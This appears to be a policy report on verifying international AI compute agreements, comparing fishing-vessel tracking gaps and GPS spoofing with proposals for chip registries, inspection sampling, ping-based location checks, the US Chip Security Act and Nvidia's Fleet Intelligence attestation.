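When Welch and colleagues tested the method on a set of labelled gaps, 86% of those it classed as deliberate were correctly classified. If the same held for the whole data set, nearly 8,000 of the events would not be deliberate. The method also misses deliberate gaps that are shorter than 12 hours or close to shore, so the true number of events could well be higher. Fleets that use AIS widely look worse because a vessel without AIS cannot switch it off. Spanish vessels had the largest share of activity hidden, up to 14%, and American vessels had up to 8%.

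For a data center, the equivalent evidence would be how reliably the site had reported in the past and whether other sites on the same network were still reporting. An inspectorate would need months of ordinary data to recognise an unusual gap.

### Why crews switch off

Piracy is the best-known legitimate reason for a ship to stop transmitting. Under an IMO guideline quoted by Marine Log, a master who believes that AIS endangers the ship may switch it off, for example where pirates operate, and should record the reason in the logbook. A later guideline also allows for the master's judgement. Many of the AIS gaps among tuna boats that fish with purse seines (large nets that close around a school) occurred near pirate activity off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea.

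Fishing crews also stop transmitting to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. This probably explains a cluster of gaps among American trawlers off Alaska, where fishing is closely managed. US authorities could still follow those boats through VMS, so the gaps hid them only from rivals and the public. A feed that only the authorities can see therefore removes one honest reason to stop transmitting. It would do the same for an AI company willing to show its activity to an inspectorate but not to competitors.

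Other patterns were more suspicious. Welch and colleagues trained a model to predict where vessels disable their AIS from eight features of each location. The most important feature was the presence of waiting refrigerated cargo vessels, to which fishing boats can transfer their catch without visiting a port. Disabling was also common just outside the 200-nautical-mile zones in which coastal states control fishing. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and it was charged with fishing illegally inside the zone.

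The reasons for a gap in transmission can overlap, and no statistical test can determine the crew's intent from the gap. Even in the suspicious areas, a transfer of fish between vessels during a gap may be legal. Welch and colleagues found one such transfer only because the crew had left a separate transmitter running on its fishing gear, and both vessels had permission.

### Vessels that never transmitted

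In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for vessels that did not appear in public AIS data. They used satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, to find vessels in coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, and trained software to separate fishing vessels from others. They compared each detection with 53 billion AIS positions and counted a vessel as not publicly tracked if no position matched.

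Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. The satellites detected an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. These figures imply that roughly 21,000 fishing vessels were not publicly tracked at any given time.

Most of these crews may not have broken any rule. AIS requirements vary with a vessel's country, size and activity, and satellite reception is poor along some busy coasts. Governments can also restrict the data that receivers on shore collect. A boat that sent VMS reports to its government but had no AIS would still count as not publicly tracked. Much of the 72–76% is therefore a gap in coverage, whereas Welch and colleagues measured vessels that had AIS and seemed to turn it off. The two figures also come largely from different waters, so subtracting one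 from the other would be misleading.

Some of the hidden fishing looks illicit. Between 2017 and 2019, the world's densest concentration of fishing vessels was off the west of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Activity there peaked every May, when China stops fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic.

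Uneven coverage also distorts comparisons between countries. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues detected. A compute feed with the same weakness would overstate the share of compute held by countries with the strictest reporting rules.

Combining two sources can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* does this with AIS and radar. In the simplest version of the calculation, suppose 100 boats in an area are broadcasting and the radar detects 60 of them. If it also detects 30 boats that are not broadcasting, there are probably about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 silent boats in all, including about 20 that both sources missed. This assumes that radar detects silent boats as easily as the others, which will be wrong if the silent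 ones are smaller.

An inspectorate could try the same with data centers by asking analysts to search satellite images of a country without telling them which sites the state has declared. If they found 80% of the declared sites and four undeclared ones, a reasonable first estimate would be about five undeclared sites in total. That estimate would probably be too low, since a state would take more trouble to hide an undeclared site.

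A search can also provide evidence against hidden activity. The longline study found almost no activity in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati from either source, which suggests that no large hidden fleet was working there.

### False positions and jammed signals

A vessel that sends false positions can make its tracking record look complete, whereas one that stops transmitting leaves a visible gap. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (October 2026) summarised an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London, which found that at least 12 sanctioned Russian oil tankers had sent false positions in the Black Sea using identical devices. Six of them appeared in two places at once. On 27 August, the tanker *Pirop* appeared both near the Bosporus and about 800 km away.

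Sanctions are one reason tankers hide their locations. European and British authorities have sanctioned nearly 700 tankers over about two and a half years, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). Analysts cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) say crews are also trying to avoid Ukrainian drone attacks. This is a safety reason much like avoiding pirates, even if the crew is also breaking sanctions.

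In another case, around 21 November 2026, tracking websites showed a nonexistent Iranian supertanker, *Khat Shekan*, passing a US naval blockade at the Strait of Hormuz. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring firm TankerTrackers said within hours that the ship did not exist, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements. AIS records could not have settled whether the ship was real, because AIS was the source of the error.

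A ship can broadcast a false position without its crew's involvement. Ships take their position from GPS, and someone on shore can drown out the satellite signals (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels over the winter of 2024–25 and found 31 areas with persistent anomalies. At least 22 of them showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing, because many ships in one area appeared to move together in physically impossible ways.

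This interference can be dangerous. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025 in an accident attributed to GPS spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS. Interference also happens away from wars. On the night of 29 January 2026, it affected seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026). VMS units usually rely on the same navigation satellites, so spoofing can make them report false positions too.

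The pattern of a fault can therefore help to show who caused it. If the reported positions of all ships in an area jump at once, the cause is probably outside the ships, but if only those of sanctioned tankers jump, it is probably on board. An inspectorate could apply the same test to data centers. A failure that hit every customer of one network provider would look like an outage, while one that hit only the sites of a single AI developer would justify an inspection. Chips can also report false locations, so a registry would need an independent way to check them.

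### What a silent fishing boat must do

The EU's current rules for silent VMS units have applied since 10 January 2026. They come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which sets out what the boat and the authorities must each do:

- From the moment the master detects the fault or learns of it, the master must send the boat's position by other means at least every four hours.
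- A master who fails to do so must send the data at once or return to port.
- If the authority has received nothing for 12 hours, it must contact the master or the boat's operator without delay.
- Once in port, the boat may not leave until its flag state confirms that the unit works. The state can make exceptions, for example when a repair is delayed.
- After more than three such silences in a calendar year, the flag state must have the unit thoroughly checked and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it.

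If a unit fails just after sending a position and nobody on board notices, the authority contacts the master after 12 hours, and the master's first manual report may take another four. In those 16 hours, a boat travelling at 10 knots could cover 160 nautical miles, or about 300 km. The 12-hour limit will stay the same when boats start reporting every half hour, so the authority will respond no sooner, though 24 reports will have been missed by then instead of today's six.

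The manual reports are also weaker evidence than the automatic ones, because they depend on the master's honesty. A master whose unit breaks can finish the trip as long as the manual reports continue, and a dishonest master could report false positions for the rest of it. The authority must label these reports as manual in its database so that they aren't later mistaken for automatic ones.

An older EU rule for deep-sea fishing, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2347/2002* (2002), was stricter in some respects. Before its repeal, it required masters to report every two hours and treated repeated lapses as a serious breach of fisheries law. Britain still requires reports every four hours and bans vessels from leaving port with a faulty unit, according to *General Conditions for Access to Waters and Resources*.

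Other countries' patrols and satellites provide a check on the reports. If a coastal state detects a foreign fishing boat in its waters and has no position data for it, it must tell the flag state and, where possible, the master. But the two radar satellites that Paolo and colleagues used passed over a typical stretch of coast only about every six days, so a 12-hour silence starting at a random time would have had about an 8% chance of including a pass. Radar also misses some boats, including up to 30% of those 25 metres long.

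### Rules for a silent data center

An agreement on compute could set a much shorter deadline than 12 hours. Large data centers have staff on duty all night and usually more than one network connection, so someone should be able to answer a query within about an hour. The right limit on silence depends on what the feed reports. A feed that only lists the chips in a building could be silent for a day or two without much harm, because installing or removing thousands of chips takes time. For a feed that shows what the chips are doing, the limit should match the grace period for missing data.

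The operator would then send a fallback report at fixed intervals, with a named person responsible for it, and the recipient would mark it as manual. The site's instruments should keep recording during the outage, as VMS units do. If the connection alone had failed, the stored readings would fill the gap once the connection was restored. If the readings were also missing, the inspectorate would know that the instruments had failed or that somebody had interfered with them.

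Negotiators could write equivalent rules for data centers. Instead of returning to port, an operator that sent neither the feed nor the fallback report might have to shut down the affected chips or admit an inspector. The equivalent of the rule against leaving port could be a ban on installing more chips or starting large new jobs until the inspectorate confirmed that the feed was repaired. Such a rule would give the operator a strong reason to fix the feed quickly, which manual reports alone would not.

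Operators would also need an equivalent of the piracy exception, since they might be right to disconnect a reporting system that hackers had broken into. EU fishing boats may switch off VMS in port if they notify the authorities first, and when they switch it on again they must be within 500 metres of their last recorded position. An operator could similarly give notice and a reason before disconnecting, and afterwards show that it still had the same chips.

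The independent check would be easier than at sea in one way, because a building does not move. An inspector who arrived two days after a failure could still count the chips, but could not see what they had been doing. Satellites would be less useful than for ships, since they can image the building but not the racks inside. The agreement should therefore include, from the start, the right to send an inspector after a facility stops transmitting, with a time limit for granting access.

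The EU's arrangement for investigating vessels that repeatedly stop transmitting would work badly for AI compute declarations. It relies on the flag state to find out whether anyone tampered with the tracking unit on its own vessel, and a rival state would have little reason to investigate a reporting gap that benefited it. The inspectorate would need to be able to examine the reporting equipment directly.

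## Chip registries as running inventories

An inspector who visits a data center after its feed has stopped needs to know which chips should be there. A chip registry could supply the list. Companies would update the registry whenever they made, sold, moved or scrapped a chip, so it would stay current between declarations. No known registry covers the world's AI chips, but a bill before the US Congress would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips.

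### A ledger of events

The most useful registry design records events and calculates totals from them. Each entry gives a chip's serial number, what happened to it, the date and who reported it. Nobody overwrites an old entry, and anyone who makes a mistake files a correction. An inspector can then work out what a site should have held on any past date.

| Event | Who reports it | Who can confirm it |
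|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The plant that packages and tests the chip | The company that designed and ordered it |
| Sale | The seller | The buyer |
| Shipment | The sender | The receiver, and customs at a border |
| Installation | The data center operator | An inspector, or the chip through hardware attestation |
| Move between sites | The site it leaves | The site it reaches |
| Failure | The operator | The manufacturer, if the chip goes back for repair |
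| Scrapping | The operator or recycler | An inspector who watches, or the manufacturer |

Sales and shipments need separate entries because a chip can change owners without leaving its rack. The registry also has to record which chips went into which server. A server often holds eight chips, and after assembly people ship and repair it as one unit.

Suppose a server maker sends 5,000 chips to a data center and files their serial numbers with the registry, which marks the chips as in transit. The data center scans what arrives and files its own list. If 4,990 numbers appear on both lists, the registry's operator asks both companies about the other ten. The IAEA's transit matching works the same way, but with batch names instead of serial numbers.

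The receiver should scan the chips before it sees the sender's list. Otherwise it may copy the list, as nuclear plants copy the material weights that shippers report. Software could hide the sender's list until the receiver has filed its own.

Matching works badly when two companies cooperate. A smuggler who controls the buyer can confirm a delivery that went somewhere else, and the registry will show a perfect match, so someone has to visit buyers and count the chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

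Scrapping is the easiest event to fake, because it permanently removes a chip from the registry. If 5% of the chips at a large site failed every year, an operator with 100,000 could report 5,000 as scrapped each year without attracting attention and sell the ones that still worked. The registry should keep a chip on the operator's account until the manufacturer receives it or an inspector sees it destroyed.

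### The balance for one site

The events at a site add up to a balance like the one for nuclear material:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − scrapped

Suppose a data center began the quarter with 92,000 chips, received 12,000, sent 3,000 elsewhere and scrapped 1,000. It should now have 100,000, and it declares that number. Chips away for repair count as departures until they return.

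If the registry lists 100,000 chips and a full count finds only 99,990, either ten chips are somewhere else or the records are wrong. The operator should be able to determine which, because the registry gives the ten unmatched serial numbers.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Counting 100,000 chips by hand would take weeks, but an inspector can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose N chips are on the list, M of them are missing, and the inspector draws n serial numbers at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance that all M escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − P, where P is the wanted probability of finding at least one gap, and solving for n gives:

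n ≈ N[1 − (1 − P)^(1/M)]

With N = 100,000, M = 1,000 and P = 95%, the answer is about 300 chips, which take 25 hours of work at five minutes each.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 16 | 17,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The required sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips that is missing. A site with a million chips and 10,000 missing also needs a sample of about 300. An inspector can therefore find large diversions by checking a small sample, but would have to query every chip electronically to find small ones.

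The formula works only if serial numbers cannot be copied. A printed label is easy to forge, so an operator could sell 1,000 chips and put copies of their labels on broken ones. Hardware attestation is a better check. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it should hold. If someone can extract the key, this check fails too.

The operator also must not know in advance which chips the inspector will check, or have enough time to bring in chips from another site. If a company has several data centers close together, inspectors may have to visit them on the same day. The inspector should spread the sample over about 300 servers, because someone who diverts 1,000 chips will probably take 125 whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would then find missing chips only about a third of the time.

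A sample drawn from the registry can reveal missing chips but not unregistered ones. To find unregistered chips, the inspector has to pick chips at random in the data hall and look them up in the registry. Neither check can reveal a building that nobody has listed.

### What the proposals want a registry for

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors would later examine. This works only if inspectors can find the chips, so the proposal also includes monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from building up a large untracked stock.

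*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) has the narrower aim of enforcing American export controls. It proposes a registry of exported chips and random inspections of the buyers. The US government could introduce both without a treaty by making them a condition of sale. But a registry based on export rules would not cover chips that never leave the United States, the ones a foreign rival would care about most.

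Scher and Thiergart consider how rival states could check each other. Inspections followed by security cameras could start immediately. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, using mechanisms built into new chips or a second processor added beside existing ones. States could then be checked without admitting foreign inspectors, and might reveal only a chip's general location, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Both options depend on a secure supply chain, since a camera in a declared hall can't detect chips that a smuggler diverted on the way there.

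*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most restrictive plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and move all large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same limit would allow six of Google's TPUv7s or 106 H20s instead.

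Consolidation makes a registry easier to enforce. If inspectors found 500 H100s in a warehouse, the chips' presence there would already be a breach, so inspectors would not have to show that they were missing from a list. Sampling could not enforce the 16-chip limit, though, because finding a gap of 16 at a site with 100,000 chips would mean checking 17,000 of them, as the table shows. The plan relies on inspectors having continuous access to the monitored sites, at least at first.

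The burden would fall on small users. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers would have to move at least one or accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues think the risk of human extinction justifies such measures, but acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Governments that disagree about the risk could still use a registry for a looser agreement that sets a higher limit or only requires reporting.

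### Chips sold before the registry began

A registry that recorded only new chips would miss the existing ones, around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate. If the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the old chips would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three, even if none were retired. In an unrestricted market, a registry could therefore almost leave out the old chips and wait for their share to shrink.

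An agreement that slowed growth would remove that advantage. If the stock grew by 20% a year, chips bought before the agreement would still make up 58% of it after three years. A stricter agreement therefore depends more on finding those older chips.

The natural place to start is manufacturers' sales records, which should list serial numbers and first buyers. The national authority could ask each buyer where its chips are now and, if it has resold them, to whom. The authority will lose track of chips wherever a reseller has closed or kept poor records. An amnesty with a deadline would encourage owners to come forward. The registry could list untraced serial numbers separately, so that the other side would at least know how large the uncertainty was.

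Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies look for the rest, using mandatory reports, public information, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site. Most of these methods work much better against a large cluster than against a few servers in an office.

### Chips made outside it, and who would keep the books

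A registry that the United States ran alone would have no entries for Huawei's chips. American firms could report what they sold, but Chinese factories would have no duty to report to Washington, and outside estimates of Chinese production are too uncertain to replace those reports. To include those chips, the registry would need China's participation and some access to its factories.

Even with access, production is hard to count exactly. A factory makes many chips on one silicon wafer, and some do not work. Suppose 70% of a factory's chips work but the factory reports 60%. One in seven working chips would then never enter the registry, and an inspector who counted only the wafers would not notice. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the final tests or see the rejects destroyed.

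Manufacturers hold the best records of where chips start out, but a government would be unwise to rely on a foreign company's database to verify its rival's compliance. A national authority has legal power only over local owners. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, a council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. A technical body coordinates verification, and each country also continues its own checks.

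The most practical arrangement is probably for each country to keep its own register in a common format and send copies to an inspectorate, which matches transfers across borders. The IAEA already works much like this. This arrangement also keeps each state answerable for its entries, whereas responsibility would be less clear if companies reported directly to an international database.

### Checking location by signal delay

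A chip can help to confirm its own entry. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 150 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to 100 km. A cautious inspectorate would use the larger figure, because a cheat might use a radio link, where signals travel faster than in fibre.

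Suppose an exporter has permission to sell a chip to a data center in southern Malaysia, and the server that times the chip's replies is in Singapore. If a reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, so the check rules out China by a wide margin.

A slow reply is much less informative because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to sign. A chip on a congested network in Malaysia might take 20 milliseconds to reply and look as if it could be in Shenzhen. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. The location will usually still be uncertain by hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify a large country but not to distinguish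 Shenzhen from Hong Kong.

Locating chips by ping suits export controls better than compute declarations. The United States mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, while a treaty partner would want to know which building it is in. A ping from another city cannot show whether an operator has moved a chip from a declared hall to a secret one across town. A trusted server inside the data center would help, but one millisecond of unexplained delay would still add 150 km to the radius within which the chip could be.

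The private key is the main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and use that computer to answer for a chip on another continent. Without the key, a nearby computer could only forward the question to the real chip, and the extra distance would show up as a longer delay. Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not answer at all. The registry would need a rule for them, as fisheries authorities have for boats that stop transmitting, and inspectors would have to count the spares in storage.

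### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest any legislature is known to have come to creating part of such a registry. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to be able to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

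Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The definition appears in full in a later version of the text, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the House's annual defense bill in June. It permits four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under its continuous control or from another body that Commerce considers reliable
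- ping-based location checks with a trusted server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds gives significant confidence

Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by company. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips to supply the information. This record would be most of an event ledger, but keeping it is optional because the text uses the word "may".

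Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The argument is sound but limited, because the June text exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The record could help Washington check what other countries declared, but those countries could not use it to check American stocks.

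Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips for the day. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random visits at short notice. The deadlines are harder to fix. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, and the committee extended that to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. If the bill became law this month and Commerce used its full year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow to roughly 2.5 times its current size before the first requirement applied.

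The June text is weaker than the committee's March text in at least one respect. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell Commerce whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the June text says the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a chip could stop answering pings and the government might never find out. The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. It does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or features such as a kill switch.

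As of 5 December 2026, the act is not law. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and that Beijing objected. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, more cautiously calls his agreement a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the bill.

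The final text of the defense bill was still unpublished on 4 December, so which version of the act it will contain is uncertain. If the act is included, it will very probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor who used to design chips as a physicist, described a different response from Nvidia in an MIT Technology Review article published on 12 November. He said the company's representatives "never put anything in writing", but when the discussion turned to technical safeguards, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according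 to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, so it would be weak evidence alone. But before the bill was introduced, independent technical experts had told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips contained much of it. Nvidia's fleet software can also indicate which country a chip is in. The association's objection is strongest against pings that must withstand attack by a determined state, since nobody has shown that a chip's key would survive one. It is weak against the act as a whole, because Commerce could satisfy the text with audits and inventories, which companies have long carried out.

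Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Owners could not use a chip they had failed to register, which would give them a much stronger reason to keep the registry up to date than the threat of an occasional audit.

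## Telemetry from the chips themselves

A registry depends on companies to report what happens to each chip. AI chips can supply some of this information themselves, because they contain sensors that operators use to spot overheating and faults. Nvidia collects these readings through Fleet Intelligence, a service it previewed in December 2025. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest. It is free to anyone who owns, runs or rents Nvidia's data center chips, and shows them an inventory of their machines by site.

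Data from a chip could help to show that the chip exists and is genuine, which an inventory requires. It could also help to show what the chip is doing, but that matters only if the agreement also limits how states use their chips. The evidence that a chip exists and is genuine is much better than the evidence of what it is doing, because the chip signs it.

### From the sensor to the server

Suppose a chip is drawing 650 watts. A sensor measures the power, and the driver, the software through which the computer controls the chip, reads the sensor. A management library called NVML makes the reading available to other programs. One of these, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), gathers readings from all the chips in the machine. A small program called the agent then takes them from DCGM and sends them over the internet to Nvidia, by default once a minute. Nvidia's *Architecture* sets out this chain,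 and the operator has some control over nearly every link in it:

| Stage | What happens there | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | The chip measures its own power draw | Very little, since Nvidia supplies the firmware and hardware attestation should reveal a change |
| Driver and NVML | Software on the machine reads the sensor | The operating system they run on |
| DCGM | It gathers readings from every chip in the machine | Its installation, and the address where the agent looks for it |
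| Agent | It adds the machine's details and site label, and sends the data | Whether it runs, what it sends, how often, and which site it names |
| Network | It carries the data to Nvidia | The connection |
| Nvidia's server | It stores and displays the data | How long the data stay there |

The agent's settings, listed in Nvidia's *Configuration*, let the operator choose any reporting interval from one second to 24 hours, leave out the readings or the machine's details, and switch off the inventory or hardware attestation. Nvidia's *Usage* describes a single command that disconnects the machine from the service. These options are reasonable for customers, who expect to control their own computers, but an agreement would have to fix the settings in advance and treat an unannounced change as a reporting gap.

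Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so an operator can check that it sends only data about the machine and cannot change the machine's settings. A suspicious government would probably insist on being able to check this. But an operator with full control of the machine could run an altered copy, and Nvidia's server might not detect the change.

The default settings also handle outages poorly. Each transmission covers only the last minute, and the agent retries a failed transmission up to three times. After an hour without a connection, the server would probably lack most of that hour's readings, although the machine keeps them for 24 hours. A version for a treaty should send the stored readings once the connection returns, as the tracking units on EU fishing boats must.

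### Hardware attestation step by step

By default, the agent also checks once a day that each chip is genuine and unmodified. The check works as follows:

1. The agent obtains a fresh random number from the service and passes it to the chip.
2. The chip measures its own state. A measurement here is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of code or a group of settings. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the chip at start-up and while running, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto it.
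3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a private key stored on it. A certificate links the key to Nvidia.
4. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and driver.
5. The service reports a pass or a fail.

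A chip with modified firmware would fail the check because its measurements would differ from the reference values. If the operator sent yesterday's evidence again, it would contain the wrong random number. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the signed result also includes the chip's model and unique identity, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is on.

Checking each chip once a day at a site with 100,000 chips means about 70 checks a minute. An inspector who spent five minutes on each chip would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all once. Daily checks of every chip could reveal the small diversions that sampling misses.

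A pass does not show where the chip is, because the site label comes from the operator's agent. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide says customers must now set the label through the agent instead of on Nvidia's website, but the customer chooses it either way. A chip could pass every day while the inventory listed it in the wrong city, so the recipient would need a separate location check. The measurements also do not include power or utilization. The chip signs a statement about its firmware, but its power readings reach Nvidia through software that the operator runs.

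### What a pass is worth to an inventory

The simplest use of the results would be to compare them with a chip registry. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips at a site, and 99,000 of them pass on a given day. The recipient has good evidence that those 99,000 exist and that the operator can reach them. It knows nothing new about the other 1,000, which might be broken, switched off, in storage or in another country. An inspector could look for those 1,000 serial numbers instead of sampling the whole site.

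The comparison can also expose an unregistered chip, but only if the operator connects that chip to the service. Fleet Intelligence shows only the machines a customer has enrolled, so hardware attestation can help confirm that a declaration is correct but does almost nothing to show that it is complete.

Chip telemetry is most useful against a state or company that claims to have chips it no longer holds. A buyer who had secretly resold 1,000 chips could not forge passes for them without their keys. Export control is mainly concerned with this kind of false claim, because the seller wants to know that the approved buyer still has the chips. But under an agreement that capped compute, a state would usually be tempted to declare too few chips, and it could hide the rest simply by keeping them disconnected.

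Software errors can make even an honest inventory inaccurate. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record that an early version showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. In another case, if the management software could not detect one chip in a machine, the agent failed to send any of that machine's details. Nvidia corrected both faults, and the agent now reports whichever chips it can detect, so a server with eight chips may appear to have seven. An inspectorate should identify chips by the identity in the signed result, and ask about a change in the count before treating it as a breach.

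Customers can also have the service remove machines that have been offline for a set time. The removed machines stay in the inventory reports, and Nvidia keeps a record of the removals. Removing them makes a data center manager's screen easier to read, but a treaty inventory should keep offline machines on the state's account, as it should with chips reported as scrapped.

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The report resembles a declaration and could be a useful attachment to one, but it can't replace attestation by the state, because the signature shows only that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has changed it since.

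### Who has to use it

Nvidia presented the service in 2025 as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a voluntary tool might do little against smugglers, who could decline to install it.

Fleet Intelligence is still voluntary for most customers, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They must use the software to prove where their chips are, and a new head of compliance will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance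 push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia had reportedly already required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

The new requirement comes from a supplier, so the obvious sanction is to stop selling to a company that refuses. That could work well on a neocloud that needs next year's chips. It would have less effect on a buyer that already had all the chips it wanted, and none on a government that had stopped buying from Nvidia.

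The service also covers a small part of the world's compute so far. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. If that figure is roughly right, the chips would make up less than 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for May 2026, even if each were equivalent to three H100s.

### Which chips it can check, and who does the checking

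Fleet Intelligence can collect readings from five generations of Nvidia's data center chips, starting with Ampere (2020). Its hardware attestation covers only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* states that chips from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, can use the service only without attestation. Hopper includes the H100 and the H20, so this attestation is unavailable for much of the stock that an agreement would have to count first.

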